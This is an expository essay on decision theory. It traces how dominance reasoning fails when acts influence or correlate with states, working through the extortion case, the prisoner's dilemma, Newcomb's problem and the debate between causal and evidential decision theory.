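# When the dominance principle fails in games against a predictor

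## The dominance principle and the condition it depends on

The dominance principle is a rule in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that affects the outcome. Under this rule, if one option would turn out better than another whatever the unknown facts are, she should not choose the worse one. The rule is attractive because she can apply it without working out how likely anything is.

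However, since the 1960s philosophers have described cases in which an agent who follows the dominance principle should expect to end up poorer than one who does not. The best known, such as Newcomb's problem of 1969, involve a predictor, which is anything that fixes part of the situation according to its forecast of the agent's choice. Dominance reasoning can also fail in ordinary situations without a predictor, where it is easier to see what the reasoning needs in order to work.

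### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists set out a choice as a table. Each row is an act, something the agent can choose. Each column is a state, a way the world may be; the states exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Where a row meets a column stands the outcome, usually with a number for how much the agent values it (its utility). *Decision Problems*, a book chapter on the subject, has a small example about getting across town:

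| | Light traffic (probability 0.5) | Heavy traffic (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Take a bus | 3 | 0 |
| Walk | 1 | 1 |

The bus is better in one column and worse in the other, so the agent needs the probabilities. To find an act's expected utility, she multiplies each number in its row by the probability of its column and adds the results. For the bus this is 3 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 1.5, and for walking it is 1, so she should take the bus. If the chance of light traffic were below one third, she should walk.

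Some tables need no such sum. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, take this one from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who attached no story to it:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Act 2 | 8 | 3 |

Act 1 has the better outcome in both columns. It strictly dominates Act 2, which means it gives a better outcome in every state. If State 1 has probability *p*, the expected utility of Act 1 exceeds that of Act 2 by 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, which is positive for any *p*. An agent who maximizes expected utility will therefore choose Act 1 even if she has no idea what *p* is.

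An act weakly dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. If the 3 in the table were a 4, Act 1 would still dominate Act 2, but only weakly, and an agent certain of State 2 would have no reason to prefer either act. The disputes over predictors concern strict dominance, where an agent who is certain of the state always has a reason to prefer the dominant act.

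### Savage's sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic statement of this kind of reasoning in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A businessman is thinking of buying a piece of property, and he believes that the next presidential election matters to the purchase. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. So he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. If a person would prefer one act to another on learning that some event had happened, and also on learning that it had not, he should prefer that act while he knows neither.

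This reasoning seems hard to dispute. The businessman would make the same decision whichever way the news came out, so he seems to have no reason to wait for it or pay for it. Savage wrote that, except perhaps for the assumption that preferences form an ordering, he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance."

Savage did not make the principle an axiom, because it refers to what a person knows and he thought a formal treatment of knowledge would require more postulates. According to Baccelli and Hartmann's *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2023), he instead kept it as an informal idea and used it to motivate two postulates, P2 and P3, in his theory of expected utility. P2 makes the ranking of two acts independent of what they yield in states where they yield the same thing. P3 makes the ranking of two outcomes independent of the event in which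 the agent receives them. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, given a complete and transitive ranking of acts, each postulate is equivalent to a dominance condition. Dominance reasoning is thus part of the foundations of the standard theory, and anyone who gives it up altogether has to rebuild much of that theory.

Savage implicitly assumed that no act makes a state more or less likely. He attached one probability to each column of the table, and that probability is the same for every row. The assumption is harmless in the presidential example, since one man's property deal will not change the outcome of a national election.

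### Extortion, disarmament and a local election

Now take a case where the act does make a difference. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe a moviegoer who has just parked her car. An extortionist, whom she has excellent reason to trust, offers her a deal. If she pays him $10, he will see to it that her windshield is in one piece when she comes back; if she does not, he will smash it. A new windshield costs $1,000. In dollars, her table looks like this:

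| | Windshield intact | Windshield broken |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −10 | −1,010 |
| Do not pay | 0 | −1,000 |

Not paying is $10 better whether the windshield is intact or broken, so it strictly dominates paying. But she should pay, because she loses $10 if she does and $1,000 if she doesn't.

The mistake is comparing the two acts within a column. Suppose she refuses and returns to a broken windshield. It would be absurd for her to console herself that the windshield was broken anyway and she at least saved $10, because it would not have been broken if she had paid. Paying would have led to the outcome in the other column, so the relevant comparison is between −10 at the top left and −1,000 at the bottom right.

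The case also doesn't depend on the extortionist always keeping his word. Paying lowers her expected loss if it reduces the chance of breakage by more than one percentage point, because one percent of $1,000 is the $10 she pays.

Spencer and Wells adapted the story from a 1999 book by the philosopher James Joyce, but examples of this type are older. Richard Jeffrey used nuclear disarmament in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). His example assumes that a country would be better off disarmed whether there is war or peace. Dominance reasoning then leads to disarmament, however large or small the advantages are, but it leaves out deterrence. If weapons make war less likely, a country may do better to stay armed, accepting a slightly worse outcome in either case in exchange for a much better chance of peace. Jeffrey concluded that the argument needs an extra premise, that the probability of each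 state (here, war or peace) is the same whichever act the agent performs.

To handle cases where that premise fails, Jeffrey added a second table to the table of values, giving the probability of each state *given each act*. In Nozick's abstract example, suppose that State 1 has a probability of 0.1 if the agent performs Act 1 and 0.9 if she performs Act 2. Act 1 then has an expected value of 10 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6, and Act 2 has an expected value of 8 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 7.5. Act 2 has the higher expected value even though Act 1 still has the higher number in both columns. The earlier proof that Act 1 must have the higher expected value doesn't apply here, because it used the same *p* for both rows and the probability of State 1 now depends on the act.

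Jeffrey later used Savage's own businessman to make the point in *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982), a survey arguing that principles of this family are acceptable only with suitable qualifications. In his version, the election is for mayor, and the businessman believes, perhaps with good reason, that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, adds that the businessman expects a Democratic mayor to be a disaster for the city. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Democratic win is worth −100 to him and a Republican win 0, that owning the property adds 10 in either case, and that buying raises the Democrat's chances from 50% to 70%. Then buying has an expected utility of 0.7 × (−90) + 0.3 × 10 = −60, against −50 for not buying. So he should not buy the day before the election, even though he would be glad to buy the day after, whoever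 had won.

One remedy is for the moviegoer to redraw the table with the states "the threat is real" and "the threat is a bluff, and my windshield is safe either way". Paying costs her $10 in both states. Refusing costs $1,000 if the threat is real and nothing if it is a bluff. Her choice doesn't affect which state is true, and neither act dominates, so she has to consider how likely a bluff is, as she should. Whether one act dominates another can therefore depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities, and some divisions are unsuitable for dominance reasoning. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. According to Spencer and Wells, both camps in the dispute over Newcomb's problem agree that the unrestricted principle fails.

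### Causal and probabilistic independence

The agreement stops at the word "independent", which has two meanings here.

A state is *probabilistically* independent of the acts if its probability is the same given each of them, so that P(S | A) = P(S | B) for any two acts A and B. This was Jeffrey's condition. It requires that performing an act give no evidence about which state obtains.

A state is *causally* independent of the acts if the choice among them can neither bring it about nor prevent it. Dorst reports that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper define a state as causally independent of the choice between A and B if it would obtain were the agent to do A exactly when it would obtain were she to do B. An agent can reason from this independence only if she knows of it, so from here on a causally independent state means one that she knows her choice cannot bring about or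 prevent.

Evidence and influence usually occur together, which is why the difference went unremarked for so long, but one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time, then heads on the first toss raises the probability of heads on the second from 50% to 82%. The first toss doesn't influence the second, but both depend on the bias.

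Schmidtz and Wright discuss a case in which the same thing happens with an act. According to a hypothesis named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, smoking does not cause cancer; a defective gene causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. Suppose that this were true and that a person who enjoys smoking knew it. Her smoking would be evidence of the gene, and so of cancer to come, but giving up would not protect her. Cancer would be causally independent of her choice and probabilistically dependent on it. If causal independence is enough, smoking dominates and she may as well enjoy it. If dominance reasoning needs probabilistic independence too, this table does not license it. (Someone who is unsure whether the hypothesis is true is in a different position. Schmidtz and Wright have her take "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking does not cause cancer" as her states, and then neither act dominates.)

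The extortion case violates both conditions, so we cannot use it to decide which one is right. Paying the extortionist affects what happens to the windshield and is also evidence of what will happen to it. The disarmament and mayoral election cases violate both conditions in the same way.

Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, calls Jeffrey's condition overkill because it would rule out dominance reasoning wherever acts and states are merely correlated. In a medical study, for instance, one sex may seek treatment more often than the other, but a treatment that helps both men and women still helps people overall. Pearl therefore requires only that the event be equally probable whichever act the agent *makes* happen, which he writes as P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)), where "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation that someone has acted. Under this condition,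 the sure-thing principle follows because the expected utility of each act averages its values in the two cases with the same weights, so the act that is better in both cases has the higher average.

That is a proof only for someone who already takes the weights from interventions. Jeffrey took them from ordinary conditional probabilities, and there is a simple case for doing so. If nearly everyone who performs an act turns out to be in the bad state, someone about to perform it has reason to expect the bad state for herself, whatever the mechanism. Pearl would answer that she has learned something unwelcome about her situation but gained no reason to act differently.

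### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The same question arises in game theory, where the unknown state can be another person's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two partners in crime in separate rooms. Each can cooperate with the other by keeping silent, or defect by testifying. They choose once, and neither learns the other's choice beforehand. With the payoffs used here, higher being better, the table is as follows, and the first number in each cell belongs to the row player:

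| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore strictly dominates, and in standard game theory that settles the choice. The usual reasoning, as Joyce (2016) explains in *Causal decision theory*, is that your choice will not affect what the other prisoner does, and whichever that is, you spend less time in jail if you talk. Defecting is also better for any fixed probability *p* that the other player cooperates, because cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), which is larger by 1 + *p*.

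The other player has the same reasons to defect, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, but lowers the other player's payoff by 3 or 4 respectively. When both defect, each gains less from their own defection than they lose from the other's, and neither can prevent that loss by cooperating alone.

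It matters that the prisoners play only once, because over several rounds a partner can reward cooperation and punish defection, as Schmidtz and Wright point out, and a player's choice then influences what the partner does later. In a single round between isolated players, each player's move is causally independent of the other's, but not necessarily probabilistically independent. If the two prisoners know that they think alike, each one's choice is strong evidence of what the other is choosing.

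## Newcomb's problem in 1969: two principles, two answers

Around 1960 William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised a problem in which one kind of independence holds, the other fails, and a great deal of money depends on which one matters. He never published it. Robert Nozick learned of it at a party, through a mutual friend, Martin Kruskal of Princeton, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in the 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which introduced it to philosophers. Martin Gardner brought it to a wider audience in July 1973, in his Scientific American column on mathematical games. So many readers wrote in that he passed their letters to Nozick, whose response makes up most of the March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

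### The problem and the argument for two boxes

An agent has two boxes in front of her. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Things happen in this order:

1. A predictor forecasts her choice.
2. If he expects her to take only the opaque box, he puts $1,000,000 in it. If he expects her to take both, he leaves it empty.
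3. She chooses, and nobody alters the contents of either box.

She knows all this, and the predictor knows that she does. He also leaves the opaque box empty if he expects her to decide by a random event, such as a coin toss. Nozick suggested imagining him as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains and has often been right before. In Nozick's version, the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright set that confidence at 90%, which serves here as the predictor's reliability *r*, the probability that the prediction is right given her choice.

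| | Predictor expected one box ($1,000,000 in the opaque box) | Predictor expected two boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is $1,000 better in each column, so it strictly dominates. The columns also meet the causal condition, because the predictor has already acted and nothing the agent does now will change what is in the opaque box. Nozick considered a version in which the back of that box is transparent and someone on the far side has been staring into it for a week. Whatever that person sees, both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Schmidtz and Wright imagine the agent walking out the door with the opaque box when someone runs up and offers her a thousand-dollar bill, which she should surely take.

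Many of Gardner's readers thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor, and objected that he would have predicted this. Nozick answered that these readers had misunderstood two-boxers. A two-boxer expects to find the opaque box empty and go home with $1,000. She takes both boxes anyway because she thinks that if the opaque box is empty, taking it alone would leave her with nothing.

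### The argument for one box

Suppose instead that the agent asks what her choice indicates about the prediction. If she takes only the opaque box, there is a 90% chance that the predictor foresaw it and put the million in. If she takes both, there is only a 10% chance that the million is there. With these conditional probabilities, Jeffrey's method gives:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
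- Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

By this reckoning one-boxing is worth almost nine times as much.

The predictor does not have to be nearly this good. Write *M* for the million and *K* for the thousand. One-boxing has an expected value of *rM*. Two-boxing has an expected value of (1 − *r*)*M* + *K*, since the agent gets the thousand for certain and the million only if the predictor is wrong. The two are equal when

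*rM* = (1 − *r*)*M* + *K*

2*rM* = *M* + *K*

*r* = (*M* + *K*) / 2*M* = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005.

At any higher reliability, one-boxing has the higher expected value. If the predictor is right 501 times in 1,000, one-boxing is worth $501,000 on average and two-boxing $500,000. The threshold is so low because $1,000 is small compared with $1,000,000. With the 90% predictor, the transparent box would have to hold $800,000 for the two choices to have equal expected value.

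Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out the 0.5005 cutoff and saw no further problem. Nozick pointed out that this calculation treats each extra dollar as worth as much to the agent as the last, and that the cutoff moves under other assumptions. The political scientist William Riker suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers merely value money differently. Nozick replied that two people can agree about every ordinary gamble and still disagree about this one.

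The economist William Bamberger raised a more serious objection. He wrote that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they should compare the payoffs open to a given individual. Nozick agreed that only the individual's payoffs matter, but the individual still needs probabilities to work them out, and the dispute is about whether those probabilities should vary with her act.

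### Redrawing the table

The problem looks different if the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong":

| | Prediction right (probability 0.9) | Prediction wrong (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The four amounts are the same as before, but the two in the bottom row are swapped, so neither act dominates. The probability of each column is the same whichever act the agent performs, so even Savage's method gives an expected payoff of $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two.

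Many of the letter writers took this to be the solution. "Right" and "wrong" meet Jeffrey's condition of probabilistic independence and "full" and "empty" do not, so in their view the dominance argument does not apply. Nozick had stated this position as a rule in his 1969 essay: use dominance if and only if the states meet that condition, and otherwise maximize expected utility with the conditional probabilities. The rule gives the correct answer for the moviegoer, who should pay the extortionist. It also prevents the two tables for Newcomb's problem from supporting different choices. The contents of the box and the accuracy of the prediction are both probabilistically independent of the choice only if *r* is exactly 0.5, and then two-boxing has the higher expected payoff in either table, at $501,000 against $500,000.

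However, the columns "right" and "wrong" fail the causal condition. If the predictor expected two-boxing, the agent makes him right by taking both boxes and wrong by taking one, so her choice helps determine which column she is in. A two-boxer can therefore object to this table just as a one-boxer can object to the other. Redrawing the table doesn't settle the dispute without an argument for which kind of independence the dominance principle requires.

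### Nozick's test of influence

Nozick rejected the rule because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and if S is the father, the son will die of it too. T did not carry the gene. The same gene also inclines people toward the scholarly life. The son must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the disease. Should he play baseball because becoming an academic would make it likely that S is his father?

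Nozick called that reasoning "perfectly wild". As with smoking under Fisher's hypothesis, the choice is evidence of the gene but does not affect it. Yet under the rule, the son cannot use dominance, and if the disease is bad enough, the conditional probabilities favor choosing baseball. Another of Nozick's cases, closer to a game, involves two brothers and a gene that inclines whoever has it to the dominant act, so what one brother does is evidence of what the other will do.

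Nozick concluded from such cases that an agent should choose the dominant act when her acts do not influence the states, however strongly her choice is correlated with the state. When the acts do influence the states, as with the extortionist, dominance reasoning is out of place. On this view, both of the theories he started from need correction, because Savage's allows dominance reasoning where acts influence states and Jeffrey's uses conditional probabilities where they do not. Nozick acknowledged that he had not analyzed the notion of influence.

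Nozick had some doubts about his examples, and in a note to the essay he conceded a flaw in the father case. If the gene produces a taste for scholarship, the son already has the bad news when he notices that he would prefer graduate school, so choosing baseball should not reassure him. More generally, Nozick warned that nobody can settle a hard case just by producing a similar easy one, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who offers the parallel has to explain why the hard case is less clear.

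That burden falls on one-boxers too. One of Gardner's readers claimed that the problem is equivalent to one in which the agent moves first and openly. But in that game her move influences what the predictor does, and whether it does so in Newcomb's problem is what's in dispute. Nozick's own explanation was that the predictor fills the box because of what he thinks she will do, so her act is part of the explanation of the contents only as something the predictor has a belief about. It is easy to mistake this for influence.

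Nozick favored taking both boxes, except when the agent knows that the predictor is never wrong. In that case, he found the argument for taking one box compelling. Schmidtz and Wright doubt even this exception, because a predictor could have a perfect record for the wrong reason. Suppose the predictor has no million to give, always leaves the opaque box empty, and has someone explain this to every player. Everyone takes both boxes, so he is right every time, but nobody has any reason to give up the thousand.

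By 1993, in *The Nature of Rationality*, Nozick thought it unreasonable to be absolutely confident in either principle. Schmidtz and Wright point out that a person with absolute confidence in dominance would take both boxes even if the transparent one held only a dollar. On the figures used here, a person with the same confidence in conditional expected utility would leave the transparent box behind even if it held $799,000.

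### Whether the problem is well posed

The disagreement has lasted partly because each side finds its own answer obvious. In Nozick's words, people divide almost evenly, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". This has led some critics to suspect that the problem itself is flawed. Of the first 148 letters to Gardner's magazine, 13 called the problem's conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four said that no such predictor could exist. One complaint was that if the predictor can be almost certain what people will do, they are not free and so have no choice to make. Nozick answered that the predictor appears to foresee precisely their choices, and that predictability does not logically imply determinism. The complaint is even weaker against a predictor who is wrong one time in ten, and the break-even figure shows that the conflict remains even when the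 predictor is far less accurate than that.

The claim that the predictor is right 90% of the time could mean that 90% of the people he expects to take one box do so, and likewise for those he expects to take both. In 1975 the philosopher Isaac Levi proved that it doesn't follow that 90% of one-boxers find the million. Suppose there are a million players, and the predictor expects only 100 of them to take one box. Ninety of them do. So do 10% of the other 999,900 players, which is 99,990 people. The predictor is right about 90% of each group, but only 90 of the 100,080 one-boxers find the million. One-boxers win about $899 on average and two-boxers about $1,011, so even the calculation of expected winnings conditional on each choice favors taking both boxes.

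So the problem has to specify the probability of the prediction given the choice. Specifying it, as *r* does here, fills the gap Levi identified, but the two principles still conflict. Nozick's wording already suggested this probability, since he said that if you take both boxes, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen it.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that the right choice depends on why the predictor has been so successful. If he removes the money through a hidden trapdoor when people reach for both boxes, or if causes can work backwards in time, the agent should take one box, because her choice affects what she gets. If he has merely been lucky, she should take both. If he hypnotizes people into doing what he predicted, advice is useless to them. Schmidtz and Wright likewise think that people are drawn to one box because they do not quite believe the stipulation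 that their choice has no influence. Even slight disbelief can make one-boxing the better choice. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability *q* that a trapdoor makes the contents match her choice. If there is one, one-boxing gains her *M* − *K*; if there isn't, it costs her *K*. One-boxing is then better whenever *q* exceeds *K*/*M*, which is one in a thousand.

This may well explain why many people would take one box in practice. But it does not remove the problem, because Nozick's story includes an explanation with no trick in it. The predictor examines the agent's brain beforehand, and the brain state he finds there later leads her to choose as she does. One-boxers and two-boxers still disagree about that case when both fully accept that her choice has no influence on what is in the box. Anyone who says that she should obviously take both boxes, since she cannot affect what is in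 them, is taking the two-boxer's side.

The physicists David Wolpert and Gregory Benford, the second of whom had worked with Newcomb and reports that he would have taken only one box, offer a mathematical version of the charge. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, write *y* for the choice and *g* for the prediction, and give each side its own formula for how likely the two are to occur together:

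- The one-boxer assumes P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*)P(*y*). The predictor's accuracy fixes P(*g* | *y*), and the agent sets P(*y*). Her best course is to take one box for certain.
- The two-boxer assumes P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y*)P(*g*). The predictor sets P(*g*), and the agent sets P(*y*) independently of it. Her best course is to take both boxes, whatever P(*g*) is.

The two formulas cannot both hold in general. Take an agent who is equally likely to choose either way, and a predictor who is right 90% of the time given either choice. She takes one box in 90% of the cases where he predicted one-boxing and in 10% of the cases where he predicted two-boxing. The two-boxer's formula requires those percentages to be equal. Wolpert and Benford prove that the same conflict arises at every reliability above one half, unless the agent is certain to make one particular choice. They conclude that Newcomb conflated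 two different games, and that the answer is straightforward once someone specifies which game is being played.

Wolpert and Benford's proof is sound, but a two-boxer doesn't need the formula they attribute to her. Nozick's two-boxer expects an empty box if she takes both, so she accepts that the prediction is correlated with her choice. She denies only that her choice affects the prediction. Wolpert and Benford's model has just two variables, *y* and *g*, so it can't include a common cause. If the agent's earlier brain state is added as a third variable that influences both, a single joint distribution can describe the whole problem. One-boxers and two-boxers can then agree on that distribution while disagreeing about which probabilities should weight the payoffs.

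Wolpert and Benford consider it a merit of their analysis that it needs no concept of causation and stays the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice, even if the predictor just watches what the agent does. But a two-boxer would take only one box if the predictor filled it after watching her, because her choice would then determine what was inside.

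## Causal decision theory, 1976 to 1981: dominance over what the choice cannot affect

Nozick had argued that dominance reasoning depends on whether acts influence states, not on whether they are evidence about them. But in most choices no act dominates, so an agent who accepts his view needs a way to weigh outcomes that respects the same distinction. Gibbard and Harper (1976) proposed one in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, building on an idea of Robert Stalnaker's. By 1981 Brian Skyrms and David Lewis had published their own versions. Philosophers now call these theories causal decision theory (CDT) and Jeffrey's older method evidential decision theory (EDT).

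### Two kinds of expected utility

When a person weighs a major decision, Gibbard and Harper wrote, it is rational for her to ask what would happen if she performed each act. An answer has the form "If I were to do A, then O would happen". This is a counterfactual, which they write as A □→ O. Both theories multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add the results, but they use different probabilities:

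- EDT: V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × v(O)
- CDT: U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × v(O)

Here Σ sums over the possible outcomes O, and v(O) is how much the agent values each one. EDT uses the probability of the outcome *given* that she performs the act, while CDT uses the probability that the outcome *would result* if she performed it. If acts and states are correlated only because the acts influence the states, the two probabilities are equal, so both theories tell the moviegoer to pay the extortionist.

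Under EDT, an act's value is how glad the agent would be to learn that she had performed it. Gallow reports in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that causal theorists complain that this amounts to managing the news, because EDT favors acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse. Jeffrey had seen no real difference between preferring something as news and preferring it as an act because, in the words Gallow quotes, "you make the news".

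In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box would bring the agent the million exactly if the box is already full. Let *q* be her unconditional probability that it is full, that is, her probability before she supposes that she has made either choice. CDT then gives:

- One box: *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $0 = $1,000,000*q*
- Two boxes: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = $1,000,000*q* + $1,000

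Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever *q* is.

The predictor's reliability still affects *q*. If the agent assigns probability *p* to taking one box, then *q* = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). An agent who is undecided, with *p* at one half, values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. As she becomes sure that she will take both boxes, *q* falls to 0.1 and the values fall to $100,000 and $101,000. Two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more, so she has as much reason to take both boxes as before.

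At that point she values two-boxing at $101,000, as EDT does. But EDT values one-boxing, which she is not going to do, at $900,000, because people who take one box usually find the million. She values it at $100,000, because she thinks her box is probably empty and would still be empty if she took it alone.

### Which counterfactuals count

This calculation depends on how the agent reads the counterfactuals. She might think, "If I were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there." Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because it changes the past to fit the supposed act. Lewis and other two-boxers set such counterfactuals aside and hold the past fixed.

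Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that Gibbard and Harper's formula does not by itself justify two-boxing. Suppose the predictor is right in the actual case and would be right in every similar possible case. Then in the nearest case where the agent takes one box, the predictor has foreseen this and put $1,000,000 in it. So the formula values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000, the reverse of the ranking Gibbard and Harper wanted. Dorst adds that counterfactuals can hold without any causation. If someone went to the zoo today, it would have been true a year ago that he was a year away from going, but his going would not cause anything a year ago.

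The objection shows that the word "would" cannot do all the work. Someone has to say which facts stay fixed when the agent supposes that she acts differently. Skyrms did this explicitly, partly because he distrusted the ambiguity of ordinary counterfactuals. He had the agent consider each full description of the factors outside her influence that are causally relevant to the outcome. Lewis called such a description a dependency hypothesis, which for him says how outcomes depend on the available acts. With K for a dependency hypothesis, both men calculate

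U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K),

where the sum now runs over the hypotheses, and V(A and K) is the value of doing A if K is true.

Lewis also departed from Gibbard and Harper because they assume that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would lead to. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* illustrates how their formula fails without that assumption. Someone offers a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, so both get a probability of zero, and the formula values this terrible bet at zero, the same as refusing it. Lewis's hypotheses specify chances instead. If the agent took the bet, heads would have a chance of one half, so the bet is worth −$99.50.

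Gallow shows that the various formulas agree under fairly mild assumptions. Lewis thought that causal theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation", though Rabinowicz recalls in *Letters from Long Ago* that he found this judgment too ecumenical. The differences do not affect Newcomb's problem. With the past held fixed, the two relevant hypotheses are that the opaque box is full, with probability *q*, and that it is empty, with probability 1 − *q*.

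Lewis's formula restores Savage's assumption of a single probability for each column of the table. The old dominance proof therefore works again, and an act that does better than another under every K has the higher expected utility. The formula also avoids the moviegoer's mistake, because she can influence whether the windshield stays intact, so "windshield intact" cannot be a dependency hypothesis.

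### Causal dominance as a premise

The formula cannot settle the argument with one-boxers, since they reject it. Spencer and Wells point out that two-boxers need an argument that doesn't rely on any kind of expected utility, and that many of them think they have one:

1. If one act causally dominates another, it is not rational to choose the other.
2. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes causally dominates taking one.
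3. So the agent is rationally required to take both boxes.

The first premise is the principle of causal dominance. The case for it uses what Spencer and Wells call the *actual value* of an act, the value of the outcome that would in fact result if the agent performed it. An agent who knew the actual value of every act would choose the highest. Usually she doesn't know these values, but she can still know the order of two acts when one causally dominates the other. The opaque box would have the same contents whichever act she chose, so the actual value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher. If she takes one box, she knowingly chooses the worse act. Dominance without the causal condition doesn't provide this knowledge, as the moviegoer's table showed.

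A one-boxer can accept the second premise and everything about actual value but still reject the first premise, because she thinks the agent should care about what to expect given each act. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, offers some support for this view. In EDT, an act's expected utility is how desirable the agent finds performing it, so a causal theorist has to say that rational people sometimes choose an act they find less desirable than an available alternative. Spencer and Wells, who favor two-boxing, also reject the first premise because they think other games against a predictor refute it.

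### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers also ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Against the 90% predictor, people who take one box leave with $900,000 on average and people who take both leave with $101,000, and everybody knows this in advance. Bales (2018), in *Richness and Rationality*, gives the general argument that CDT cannot be the right theory of rational choice because people who follow it can expect to end up poorer than people who choose by another method.

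In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis wrote that he and his fellow two-boxers are not rich because they never had a choice about whether to have a million. Their boxes held no millions when they chose, he argued, because the predictor had reserved the riches for people he expected to be irrational. Gibbard and Harper had likewise concluded that a good enough predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis preferred to say that irrationality is "pre-rewarded", since the irrational act does not cause the reward. The predictor pays for a disposition that he detects beforehand, and acting on that disposition costs the agent $1,000.

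Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. In an earlier draft, Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. The figures used here support her objection. Of 100 one-boxers, about 90 find the million, so the group collects $90,000,000, but it would have collected $90,100,000 by taking both boxes. A hundred two-boxers are offered much less but take all of it, collecting $10,100,000 when they would have collected $10,000,000 by taking only one box. Chloe eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create over the long run, not the wealth they end up with.

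However, sorting people by opportunity means sorting them by what the opaque box contains, and so comparing acts within a column. An evidentialist can point out that the same method would favor refusing the extortionist, which nobody thinks is the right choice. A two-boxer will reply, correctly, that paying influences the windshield, whereas taking one box does not influence the money. But then the appeal to unequal opportunity relies on the causal condition and cannot be an independent argument for it. In Gallow's draft, Erica's own standard for a fair comparison is a long run in which people face the same choice and choose the same way every time. By that standard the one-boxers' winnings count, since every player faces the same rules with the same information.

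Lewis conceded more than the two-boxers' reply might suggest. He asked whether one-boxers have to accept his moral too. They would have to if a predictor could make *any* kind of rationality unprofitable, including theirs. So he imagined the predictor changing sides and leaving the million only when he expects the agent to do what EDT calls irrational. Lewis proved that this game is impossible. Since $1,000 is 0.001 of $1,000,000, EDT favors one box only if the probability that the box is full is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. There are three possibilities:

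- EDT favors two boxes. Then one-boxing is the irrational act, and the predictor rewards it. The box is almost certainly full given one-boxing and empty given two-boxing, so EDT favors one box after all.
- EDT favors one box. Then the predictor rewards two-boxing, and by the same reasoning EDT favors two boxes.
- EDT is indifferent. Then neither act is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. The box is almost certainly empty either way, so EDT favors two boxes.

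A predictor cannot openly reward acts that are irrational by the standard of evidential decision theory (EDT), because convincingly announcing a large reward for an act makes it rational by that standard. The predictor can therefore make followers of EDT poor in this way only by surprising them. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem cannot use surprise as an excuse, because they know what to expect.

Lewis called the result a standoff, since both sides can consistently maintain their views on whether the one-boxers' wealth proves anything. Bales also concludes that the argument from wealth does not resolve the dispute. The proof reveals an asymmetry between the theories, but this supports EDT only for someone who already thinks that rational choices should not have predictably poor results.

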